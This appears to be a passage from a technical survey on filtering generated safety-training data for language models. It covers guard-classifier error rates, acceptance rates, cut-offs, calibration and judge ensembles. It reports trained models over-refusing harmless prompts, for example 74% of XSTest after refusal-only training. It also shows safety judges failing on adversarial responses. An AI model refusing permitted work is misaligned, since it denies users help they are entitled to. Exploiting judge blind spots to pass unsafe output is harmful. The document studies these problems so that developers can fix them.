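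Haiku may have been right. GPT-4o-mini often gave a bare verdict, such as a predicted credit score range, with no disclaimer, and a cautious policy could reasonably forbid that. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they could show that the judges disagreed but not which was right. The judges' better agreement on violence should also be discounted somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests, and a plain refusal is easy to judge.

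A developer whose policy allows careful financial advice would filter out most of it if they used Haiku as the judge and left the policy out of its prompt. The judges' verdicts also depended on how an answer was worded. When the researchers paraphrased each regulated-advice response in ten ways, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on versions of the same response matched only 78% of the time, and Haiku's 85%. Some paraphrases made the endorsement stronger or more hedged, which might justify a different verdict, but others changed only the tone or the order of the points.

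### Measured rates of false rejection

The highest published rates come from harmless prompts that people or models wrote to look dangerous. *Exstill* (2026) describes a processor for running language models and also tests two guard models called Polyglot-DC against four public ones. OR-Bench hard-1k contains the thousand hardest prompts from a large set of harmless requests that seem toxic.

| Classifier | Score on XSTest | Harmless OR-Bench hard-1k prompts flagged |
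|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 90.6 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 93.0 | 82.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 90.6 | 72.7% |
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard (1.7B) | 94.7 | 14.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 89.0 | 10.6% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard (4B) | 94.9 | 7.2% |

The six classifiers score within six points of each other on XSTest, but on the harder set one flags more than twelve times as many harmless prompts as another. So a good XSTest score doesn't guarantee that a classifier won't flag difficult harmless prompts. The developers of the two Polyglot-DC models ran this comparison themselves. Some labels in such sets are also debatable, and *GLiGuard* notes that a good part of its false alarms involved prompts that a reasonable person might also have flagged.

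A judge may have a low rate of false alarms because it flags very little. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general models on a balanced set of about 1,400 harmful and harmless items from seven benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of the harmless items but missed 24.9% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%. Among the small open models from 2024, one flagged 85% of harmless items, and another missed 54% of harmful ones. Judges with fewer false alarms generally missed more harmful items, so a developer who compares only one rate could choose a much worse judge.

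Most of these tests use prompts, but Wu and colleagues measured errors on responses. Even YuFeng-XGuard, the classifier that best balanced false alarms against misses, missed 10.6% of unsafe answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones, so a filter built on it would discard about one safe answer in seven. It also flagged 15.8% of safe reasoning. Half of the models that wrote the responses had been altered to remove their tendency to refuse, so the rates for an ordinary generator could be quite different.

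### The acceptance rate of a prompt

A scorer's error rate is an average over many examples and can't show which prompts will disappear. That depends on the acceptance rate for each prompt separately. Lee and colleagues give a definition in *ThinkSafe*. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the generator answers prompt *x* with response *y*, and let φ(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the filter accepts that response and 0 if it doesn't. The acceptance rate is the total probability of the accepted responses:

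α(*x*) = Σ π(*y*|*x*) φ(*x*, *y*), summed over all possible responses *y*

The accepted distribution describes what the responses look like after filtering:

π⁺(*y*|*x*) = π(*y*|*x*) φ(*x*, *y*) / α(*x*)

Rejected responses get a probability of zero. Dividing the remaining probabilities by α(*x*) scales them up so that they add up to 1, without changing their proportions.

Suppose a generator answers the question about car thieves in three ways. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of a filter that rejects only the dangerous procedure, and of one that also wrongly rejects the overview.

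| Response | Share before filtering | Share kept by a correct harm filter | Share kept if the filter also rejects overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Safe overview | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Working procedure | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Acceptance rate α | | 40% | 20% |

With the second filter, the prompt may well stay in the training set, since one response in five passes. But the responses that pass are all refusals, so the trained model will learn to refuse a question that the policy allows it to answer in part. Counting the surviving prompts wouldn't reveal this, so the developer also has to count how many prompts of each kind still have a helpful answer.

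### Why a model's own accepted responses change it least

Lee and colleagues use these definitions to argue for letting a model write its own safety examples. The model's own distribution, restricted to accepted responses, is closer to its original behaviour than any other distribution over accepted responses. Training on those responses therefore requires the smallest change that the filter allows.

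They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For any distribution *r* that contains only accepted responses,

KL(*r* ‖ π) = −log α(*x*) + KL(*r* ‖ π⁺)

The first term measures the minimum change needed for the model to never give a rejected response. It is 0.11 when α is 0.9 and 3.0 when α is 0.05, so the model must change more on a prompt it usually answers badly. The second term measures the additional change from choosing different accepted responses, perhaps from another model, and it is zero only when *r* equals π⁺.

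By the same reasoning, filtering can do only limited damage to ordinary abilities. The average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, can differ between π and π⁺ by at most 1 − α. If the filter accepts 99% of a model's answers to a maths question, the share of correct answers in the training data can't move by more than one percentage point. Imperfect training can change the model itself further.

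The experiments mostly fit this account. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. Safety examples that Qwen3-1.7B wrote for itself had a perplexity of 1.55 under the original model, compared with 7.35 for the STAR-1 examples. When Lee and colleagues trained the same model on examples from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its average score on reasoning tests fell by 22.6 points.

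The theorem takes the filter's decisions as given. If the filter rejects every safe overview, the closest accepted distribution contains no overviews, and training on it will stop the model from writing safe overviews while preserving its other behavior.

### Requiring five safe responses out of five

SafeChain keeps a prompt only if all five of its responses pass, which strongly reduces coverage. If each response passes independently with probability α, a prompt is kept with probability α⁵.

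| Acceptance rate α | Kept with one response | Kept if any of five passes | Kept only if all five pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |

A prompt at α = 0.9 is 1.8 times as likely to survive as one at α = 0.5 with one response per prompt, and 19 times as likely under the all-of-five rule. The surviving set therefore consists mostly of prompts the model already handles, from which it learns the least.

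Requiring all five responses to pass is very good at keeping out false accepts, but it also discards difficult prompts. Suppose the generator always answers a certain prompt badly and the scorer misses 20% of bad responses. A single response would pass one time in five, but all five would pass only 0.03% of the time.

In Lee and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B, the loss of examples under the all-of-five rule brought no improvement in safety. They sampled responses without telling the model to refuse, applied the rule, and trained on what was left. Their safety average combines the harmful response rates on three test sets with the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, so lower is better. It rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after. ThinkSafe, which told the model to refuse harmful prompts and kept single responses that passed, reached 4.5%. The methods differed in both the instruction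 and the rule, so the result doesn't show how much harm the rule alone did.

### One prompt in five

*Safety for Whom?* gives the most detailed published account of coverage loss. Its team at Multiverse Computing wanted a model to refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. They generated about 40,000 harmful political prompts and instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse each one. They then used WildGuard to check whether each response was a refusal.

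With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) had no accepted refusal. WildGuard labelled 8,008 of the responses as non-refusals, and its output for the other one was unreadable. Many of these rejections were probably correct, since the generator may have written the propaganda. Other rejected responses could have been acceptable answers that declined to persuade without sounding like a refusal. The paper reports no human check that would separate the two.

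A developer can easily miss a loss of this size. An earlier version of the dataset kept no file of dropped prompts, so nobody can now tell exactly which ones it lost. Some prompts are lost before they reach the scorer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, safety measures blocked many high-risk requests during generation, leaving too few scenarios with real biological and chemical risks. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini only to change the names and places in violent requests, it refused so often that they wrote the variations by hand.

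The Multiverse team tried two repairs. The first, Escalate, retries a failed prompt in up to four stages, first with more sampling and then with a stronger instruction to refuse. It left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal, in a separately generated dataset of nearly the same size. The second, Graft, takes a refusal that passed for one prompt and attaches it to another. The borrowed refusal has to be neutral, meaning that it shares few words with its original prompt. The team also combined the two, retrying first and then borrowing refusals for the prompts that still had none.

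### Why recovered refusals need helpful answers beside them

Filling the gap with refusals led the model to refuse harmless prompts too. After four training passes through the Escalate data, which contained only refusals, Qwen3-8B refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general test sets fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but it also refused 74% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%. The drop in unsafe responses is therefore hard to attribute to better judgment, because a model that refuses nearly everything will give few unsafe responses.

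The team then added helpful answers to harmless prompts. With 5,000 answers from another model in the mixture, the refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% for the single-attempt data and 25.2% for the grafted data. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own answers to nearly the same prompts, and WildGuard confirmed that they weren't refusals, the rates were 5.2% and 4.4%. Unsafe responses rose modestly. The lower refusal rates fit Lee and colleagues' argument for using a model's own responses, but the source of the answers and the check changed together, so either could have contributed.

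Answers close to the boundary, for which the team used its pairs of harmful and benign prompts on the same subject, had a more local effect. In one pair, on Australia's 2020 refugee policy, the benign prompt asks what role the border force played and the harmful one asks for a condemnation of it. The next table shows the effect of adding 5,000 verified answers to benign prompts from such pairs, as tested on 1,539 other pairs.

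| Model and training data | Benign boundary prompts refused | Harmful boundary prompts refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without boundary answers | 53.0% | 90.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with boundary answers | 4.6% | 87.8% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, without | 82.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with | 28.7% | 81.0% | 19.2% |

Both models answered benign political questions far more often and refused harmful ones slightly less often. Refusals on XSTest barely changed, so the new examples taught the models to distinguish benign from harmful political questions rather than making them less cautious in general.

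WildGuard's check seems to have contributed little, since an earlier set of boundary answers to almost the same prompts worked about as well without it. The gain came simply from including benign examples near the boundary. This is plausible because a model without heavy safety training usually answers such questions properly, so the filter has little to remove.

The team's other set of benign examples, FakeHarm, supports this explanation. It contains harmless prompts with dangerous-looking words, such as "shoot" in the context of competitive games. WildGuard rejected 157 of 12,175 generated prompts as harmful and another 63 because the responses were refusals, so 98% passed both checks. The prompt check removed 3.5% of political metaphors and 6.3% of prompts in a journalistic or satirical style, but only 0.8% of prompts that relied on a word with two meanings. Some of those categories held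 fewer than 100 prompts, so the exact rates are unreliable.

All the training results concern one topic, political persuasion, and mostly one model. The datasets compared didn't match exactly in prompts or size. WildGuard both filtered the examples and measured refusals afterwards, so part of the improvement could be specific to WildGuard. Results also varied with the random seed, by as much as eight percentage points on XSTest. That variation is too small to explain the fall from 53.0% to 4.6%, but small differences between the repairs mean little, and the paper doesn't rank them.

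### Recovering lost prompts and answers

When the filter rejects every response to a prompt, the fix depends on whether the generator never wrote a good answer or the scorer rejected the good ones. A better scorer helps only in the second case, and generating more responses won't help there. Reading a few dozen rejected responses is usually enough to tell which problem is more common.

#### Retrying

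If each attempt passes with probability α, a prompt fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − α)*ᵏ*. At α = 0.8, four attempts lose only 0.16% of prompts. Real losses fall more slowly with each added attempt because failures are concentrated on prompts where α is much lower than average. The records for Escalate don't include how many prompts each stage recovered, so it isn't clear whether the extra attempts or the stronger instruction accounted for most of the recoveries.

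Retrying failed prompts takes a moderate amount of extra computing. If a fifth of prompts fail the first attempt, four more attempts at each would add at most about 80% to the number of responses. Lee and colleagues spent 0.45 hours generating data for the smallest Qwen3 model and 2.6 hours training on it, so even twice as much generation would have taken less time than training.

A larger problem is that every retry gives the scorer another chance to accept a bad response. Suppose the generator never writes a good response to a prompt, and the scorer misses 20% of bad ones. With one attempt, a bad response is accepted 20% of the time. With up to four attempts, stopping at the first pass, this rises to 59%. Retried examples are therefore more likely to be bad than the rest, and warrant a stricter check.

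#### Steering the generator

An instruction can raise the acceptance rate directly, as ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse does, but it also changes which acceptable responses the generator writes. In the invented car-thief example, an instruction to refuse might change the shares to 90% refusals, 5% overviews and 5% procedures. The acceptance rate would rise from 40% to 95%, but overviews would fall from 50% of accepted responses to about 5%.

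Lee and colleagues analyze this effect. If the instruction made every acceptable response more likely by the same factor, π⁺ wouldn't change. The more uneven the factors, the further the training data can move from the model's own accepted responses, and a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the change is small. They show that steering still changes the model less than copying another model does, as long as the distortion stays below a certain limit for the models in question.

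The instruction also depends on the prompt being labelled correctly. If someone mislabels the question about weeds as harmful, the generator will refuse it, and the refusal will pass a harm check. For prompts that call for a safe completion, it makes more sense to show the generator the policy, as OpenAI did in deliberative alignment.

#### Borrowing a neutral refusal

Graft takes almost no extra work because it needs no new responses, and it can fill every gap among the harmful prompts. But the borrowed text was written for a different prompt, so it can't explain what is wrong with this request or suggest a useful alternative. Heavy reuse may teach the model a stock reply. In one version, the Multiverse team limited each refusal to five uses. Graft also can't replace lost answers to harmless questions, the losses that cause over-refusal, because each answer has to address its own prompt.

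#### Sending rejects to a second judge

When the scorer is too cautious, a stronger model can review what it rejected. Li and colleagues did this to collect prompts that provoke needless refusals. One model rewrote harmless prompts to look more dangerous, and Qwen3Guard labelled the results. Gemini 3.0 Flash then checked whether the prompts labelled unsafe or controversial were really harmful. Prompts that only looked harmful went into the training set with a newly written answer, and the rest went back for rewriting, along with the reason they were judged harmful.

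The judge's instructions were to avoid being too conservative and to accept ambiguous prompts unless they contained directly harmful content. For example, it was meant to accept a question about why people often consider men less capable caregivers than women, but reject a request for ways to convince elderly neighbours that health supplements guarantee a return on their retirement savings. A professional safety annotator checked 200 of the finished prompts and found that 91% were harmless and likely to provoke a refusal. The other 9% were either harmful or too obviously harmless to be useful.

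These prompts make up half of the 2,400-example set that reduced Llama 3.1's needless refusals. Li and colleagues also trained the model on 2,400 examples of each kind alone:

| Training examples | Unsafe responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts only | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

A filter for responses could use the same arrangement, except that the second judge should get the policy and decide whether the response includes anything the policy forbids, instead of accepting ambiguous cases. Accepting them is reasonable for prompts, because someone still has to write a safe answer, but an ambiguous response may already contain a leak.

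Suppose the second judge reviews the rejects from the hypothetical filter at the start, which kept 8,650 of 10,000 examples and rejected 950 good ones and 400 bad ones. If it restores 80% of the good rejects and 10% of the bad ones, the training set gains 760 good examples and 40 bad ones, and the share of bad examples rises from 1.2% to 1.5%. The expensive model reads only 1,350 responses instead of 10,000. If the two scorers tend to miss the same leaks, the second judge will restore more of the bad rejects than this, so a person should check a sample of the restored examples before they go into training.

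## Setting the cut-off and combining several judges

A second judge that restores good examples will also restore some bad ones. Moving the cut-off involves the same trade-off more directly, since a stricter cut-off removes more good and bad examples alike. Classifiers usually default to a cut-off of 0.5, but the best cut-off depends on how common bad examples are and how much damage each kind of error does.

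### Choosing a cut-off from labelled examples

1. Draw a sample of candidates and have people label each one good or bad under the policy.
2. Run the scorer on the sample and save the scores as well as the verdicts.
3. For each possible cut-off, calculate the share of bad examples that the filter would catch and the share of good ones it would reject.
4. Decide how many false rejects would do as much damage as one false accept.
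5. Choose the cut-off with the lowest total cost.
6. Repeat for each harm category and type of response.

The filter in the earlier example caught 80% of bad candidates and rejected 10% of good ones. Suppose it was a classifier that passed examples with a harm score below a cut-off of 0.5. A lower cut-off would be stricter. The table shows the results of two other cut-offs on the same 10,000 candidates, 500 of them bad. All the numbers are illustrative.

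| Cut-off | Bad examples caught | Good examples rejected | Bad examples kept | Good examples kept | Bad share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 3% | 200 | 9,215 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 30% | 25 | 6,650 | 0.4% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 removes 75 more bad examples and 1,900 more good ones, or about 25 good examples for each bad one. The stricter cut-off is therefore better only if a false accept is at least about 25 times as harmful as a false reject. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 removes about seven good examples for each bad one. A developer who considers a false accept 10 times as harmful as a false reject should choose 0.5, and one who considers it 50 times as harmful should choose 0.2.

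The ratio depends partly on whether the developer can replace what the filter rejects. To end up with 8,650 examples at the stricter 0.2 cut-off, the generator would have to write about 13,000 candidates, 30% more than at 0.5. Generating the extra candidates would take little effort, but they don't replace the kinds of answer that the scorer always rejects, so a false reject of one of those does much more harm.

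Error rates estimated from a small sample are imprecise. A random sample of 400 candidates would contain about 20 bad ones, and if the scorer missed four of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Labelling more of the high-scoring candidates finds bad examples faster, as long as the developer weights the results to correct for the oversampling. It doesn't help find false accepts, the bad examples that pass because their scores are low. At the 0.2 cut-off, 6,675 candidates pass. If people label a random 267 of those, each labelled candidate represents 25, and they should expect to find one bad example. If they found none, they would estimate that no bad examples passed, and if they found two, they would estimate 50.

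The developer should also set aside some labelled examples and measure the final error rates on those, because the cut-off that looks best on one sample will partly fit chance features of that sample.

### How the share of bad candidates changes the choice

The stricter cut-off catches another 15% of bad examples and rejects another 20% of good ones. If *p* is the share of candidates that are bad, the number of good examples lost for each extra bad one removed is

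0.20(1 − *p*) / 0.15*p*

This is also the cost ratio at which the stricter cut-off starts to pay.

| Bad share of candidates | Bad share kept at 0.5 | Bad share kept at 0.2 | Good examples lost per extra bad one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 132 |
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 25 |
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 12 |
| 20% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 18% | 6.7% | 1.3 |

When the generator is nearly always right, the stricter cut-off discards a fifth of the good examples to remove very few bad ones. The stricter cut-off is worth using if the generator is wrong half the time, almost regardless of how one weighs losing good examples against keeping bad ones, though a better generator would help more than either cut-off.

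A cut-off that suits one generator may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the scorer's error rates don't change. The shares can differ widely, as the rejection rates in the ThinkSafe experiments suggest.

### Separate cut-offs for different examples

The same arithmetic applies to groups of prompts within a dataset. Suppose a generator writes bad responses to 10% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. The stricter cut-off is then worthwhile for harmful prompts if keeping a bad response does at least 12 times as much harm as discarding a good one, and for harmless prompts if it does at least 132 times as much. The harm from a bad response also varies, since a leak about biological weapons does more damage than a rude joke.

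The prompt can also influence the verdict, so equally safe responses may score differently between groups. When Lek and colleagues moved 250 safe responses from safe prompts to unsafe ones, Qwen3Guard's average harm score rose by 0.39, and the share of responses it labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. That share rose by 21 points for Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, showed no increase. Responses to harmful prompts therefore probably need a higher cut-off with a classifier like Qwen3Guard.

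The number of labelled examples limits how finely a developer can divide the data. Eight harm categories and three types of response make 24 groups, so 400 labelled examples would leave about 17 in each. It makes sense to begin with two or three groups and split them further only where the labels show that the scores behave differently.

### Whether a score is a probability

If a score gave the true probability that an example is bad, the developer could calculate the cut-off directly from the costs. Let *R* be the cost of a false accept divided by the cost of a false reject. Keeping an example that has probability *q* of being bad has an expected cost of *qR*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 − *q*. Rejecting is cheaper when

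*q* > 1 / (*R* + 1)

With *R* = 25, the developer should reject anything with more than a 3.8% chance of being bad.

This rule needs a calibrated scorer, one whose scores match observed frequencies, so that about 4% of examples with a score of 0.04 are bad. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group verdicts by confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it outputs. They then find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier makes 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 97% and gets 87% of them right, and another 200 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 60% right. Both gaps are 10 points, so the calibration error is 10%.

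*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) measured the calibration of nine classifiers on 12 datasets. When they classified responses, their average calibration error ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for one from the HarmBench project, with WildGuard at 18.8% and Llama Guard 3 at 24.0%. The classifiers tended to be overconfident, and most verdicts from WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had a confidence above 90%.

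The calibration error also depended on which model wrote the responses. On responses to adversarial prompts, WildGuard's error was 9.2% for those from Qwen and 37.3% for those from Koala, another open model. This is another reason to recheck the cut-off after changing generators.

Newer measurements from Lek and colleagues show that the problem remains, and that it varies widely between datasets:

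| Classifier | Calibration error on XSTest responses | On SafeRLHF | On BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2.5% | 7.4% | 26.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 3.4% | 11.2% | 27.1% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 2.1% | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 3.2% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 1.9% | 4.8% | 14.2% |

Llama Guard 3's scores are close to probabilities on one of these sets and badly off on another. Studies also disagree about the same classifier. For the smallest Qwen3Guard on BeaverTails, Lek and colleagues report a calibration error of 10.5%, while Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, report 2.1%, so a developer can't rely on either figure.

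The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's log-odds by a number *T* that the developer fits to labelled examples. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875, and a score of 0.5 stays the same. Liu and colleagues fitted *T* on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. Calibration error on responses fell for eight of the nine classifiers, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and MD-Judge's rose. They also tried a method that needs no labels, which corrects for the score the classifier gives to an empty input. This increased the error on responses for seven of the nine.

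Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it can't help a classifier tell good examples from bad. A developer who chooses the cut-off from labelled examples gets the same filter with or without it. Calibration matters more when labels are scarce, when the developer averages several scorers, or when the score decides which examples a person reads.

Some scorers give so few intermediate scores that there is almost nowhere to set a cut-off. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that reasons before giving a label with one that gives only the label. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, probably because the written reasoning had already determined the verdict. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless items, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall. The guard without reasoning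 had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. A developer who prefers a reasoning judge could run it several times on each example and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a classifier with an adjustable cut-off on the probability of "unsafe", and argues that Qwen3Guard can't offer one because its output begins with a fixed text tag. This claim comes from a rival developer and seems to be wrong, since Lek and colleagues obtained scores from Qwen3Guard that ranked examples well, presumably by reading the probabilities at the verdict instead of at the first token.

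### STAR-1 as a severe cut

STAR-1 used one of the strictest published filters. Wang and colleagues began with 40,961 harmful prompts, gave DeepSeek-R1 each one with the relevant policy, and had it write reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o then rated every example from 0 to 10 on safety, policy relevance and reasoning. They kept only the examples that scored 10 on all three, which left 2,368, or 5.8%.

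They reduced these to 1,000 by removing examples one at a time, favoring the removal of those from common sources and harm categories. At each step, they multiplied the share of the set from each example's source by the share in its harm category, and removed the example with the highest product. They exempted examples whose source or category had a below-average share.

DeepSeek-R1 is unlikely to have written unusable responses to 94% of the prompts, so most of the rejected examples were probably good enough to train on. Wang and colleagues could still discard them because they wanted only 1,000 examples and had 41 candidates for each.

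To test the filter, they trained two small reasoning models on 1,000 top-rated examples and on 1,000 with medium ratings. The table also includes results for SafeChain's 40,000 examples. Each figure is the share of responses that Llama Guard rated safe, averaged over four test sets.

| Training data | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training on these sets | 35.8% | 45.4% |
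| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| 1,000 with medium ratings | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| 1,000 with top ratings | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Models trained on the top-rated examples beat those trained on the medium-rated ones by 11.9 points on average, with little difference in general reasoning ability. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something useful. But models trained on the medium-rated examples still beat those trained on SafeChain by nine points, so nearly half of STAR-1's lead over SafeChain appeared without the severe cut. That part may come from the policies, the prompts or the stronger generator.

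Both rated sets had 1,000 examples, so the experiment shows that top-rated examples are more useful than the same number of lower-rated ones. A looser rule would have kept many more examples, but the experiment doesn't test whether the extra examples would have made up for the lower quality.

Models trained on STAR-1 also refused too much. Two of them refused an average of 31% of harmless XSTest prompts. The cut-off can't be the only cause, because the original pool held only harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless requests with answers, needless refusals fell to 22%, but the share of safe responses also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%.

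### Rules for combining judges

Adding a judge is an alternative to a stricter cut-off. The simplest rule is to keep an example only if every judge accepts it. If two judges each miss 20% of bad examples, this rule lets through 4% of them when the judges' errors are independent (0.2 × 0.2), and 20% when both judges miss the same ones.

In the running example, suppose each judge also rejects 10% of the good examples. If all their errors are independent, the pair keeps 20 bad examples and 7,695 good ones. This is better on both counts than the 0.2 cut-off, which kept 25 bad and 6,650 good. If their errors coincide, the pair keeps 100 bad and 8,550 good, the same as one judge would, so the second judge adds cost without improving the filter.

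With three judges, the developer can also use a majority vote. The table is again illustrative and assumes that the errors are independent.

| Rule | Bad examples kept, of 500 | Good examples kept, of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 100 | 8,550 |
| All three must accept | 4 | 6,926 |
| At least two must accept | 52 | 9,234 |

The majority vote reduces both kinds of error, while the unanimous rule removes almost every bad example but also removes more than a quarter of the good ones. If the judges all make the same errors, all three rows are the same. The unanimous rule resembles SafeChain's requirement that all five responses to a prompt pass, except that here several judges assess one response.

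The lowest-score rule that Yun and colleagues used for reasoning and answers can also combine judges. Like the unanimous rule, it rejects a response if any judge scores it too low, but it keeps the lowest score, so the developer can change the cut-off later without running the judges again. If three judges give a response safety scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the response fails a cut-off of 0.5, although its average of 0.68 would pass. The rule suits leaks, where one judge may detect a dangerous detail that the others miss. STAR-1 applies the same rule to three ratings from one judge. The scores must be on a common scale, so the rule can't use raw reward scores that aren't comparable across prompts.

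In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote with a confidence threshold to filter generated user queries, not responses, for training a moderation classifier. Each query already had a label, and several language models labelled it again and output a confidence level. The filter dropped a query if the majority disagreed with its label and the confidence was above the threshold. It also dropped any query labelled unsafe if the judges didn't confirm that label.

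These rules keep a query labelled unsafe only if the judges confirm the label, but keep a query labelled safe unless the judges confidently contradict it. A developer filtering responses should probably reverse the rules, because otherwise they would keep the doubtful "safe" responses, which are the most likely to contain leaks. Ilin and colleagues don't report a separate result for the vote, so its contribution to their classifier is unknown.

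### How often judges make the same mistakes

Real judges fall between independence and complete overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine judges from seven model families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled every item. Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges, which averaged 0.39, and converted it into an effective number of independent votes:

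*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by a more elaborate estimate of its errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

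These are not safety judgments. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. But the panel also had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges amount to 3.5 effective votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate the shared errors.

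If the two judges' misses had a correlation of 0.39, both would miss 0.2² + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10%, of the bad examples. This is roughly midway between the shares missed with one judge and with two independent judges. If false rejects are correlated to the same degree, adding the second judge removes 49 more bad examples from the 10,000 candidates and rejects about 520 more good ones, or about 11 for each bad one. The stricter cut-off still loses more, at 25 good examples for each bad one.

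The developer can measure the correlation between two judges' errors by having both score the same labelled sample. The share of bad examples that both accept is the pair's miss rate. The best judge to add is the one that catches the most of the first judge's misses, which may not be the most accurate judge available.

### Hard cases on which judges did little better than chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most pessimistic test of safety judges. Its researchers gave four open models adversarial prompts and ran an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, on the responses. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so the judge was wrong about 78% of these. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless, but the counts fit its remark that responses became rarer at each higher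 level of harm.

The researchers then tested four other judges on these responses, using the area under the ROC curve among other measures. This is the probability that a scorer rates a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one. Guessing gets 0.5, and the invented scorer in the cut-off table would get about 0.92. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge got between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the method used to create the adversarial prompts. At 0.5, moving the cut-off generally doesn't help, because catching 80% of the bad examples means rejecting about 80% of the good ones.

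Combining the judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. The judges' average scores didn't clearly match the human ratings either.

These rates don't apply directly to ordinary generated examples. People labelled only the responses StrongREJECT had flagged, so the test left out most plain refusals and other easy cases, on which judges would have done better. For the same reason, the test can't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. Adversarial prompts can also produce stranger text than a generator writes when it follows a policy. All four judges date from 2024.

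Some filters make a similar selection by having a second judge review only the first judge's rejects, or only the examples near the cut-off, which leaves out the easy cases. The second judge's accuracy on the whole dataset may poorly predict its accuracy on this subset, so the developer should test it on labelled examples from the subset.

### Sending the middle band to people

A middle-band rule uses two cut-offs. The filter accepts everything below the lower one, rejects everything above the higher one, and sends the rest to people. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 in the running example, people would read 1,975 candidates, 1,900 good and 75 bad. If they judged all of them correctly, the training set would have 8,550 good examples, as many as a single cut-off of 0.5 keeps, and 25 bad ones, as few as a single cut-off of 0.2 keeps. The reading would take 33 hours at a minute per candidate.

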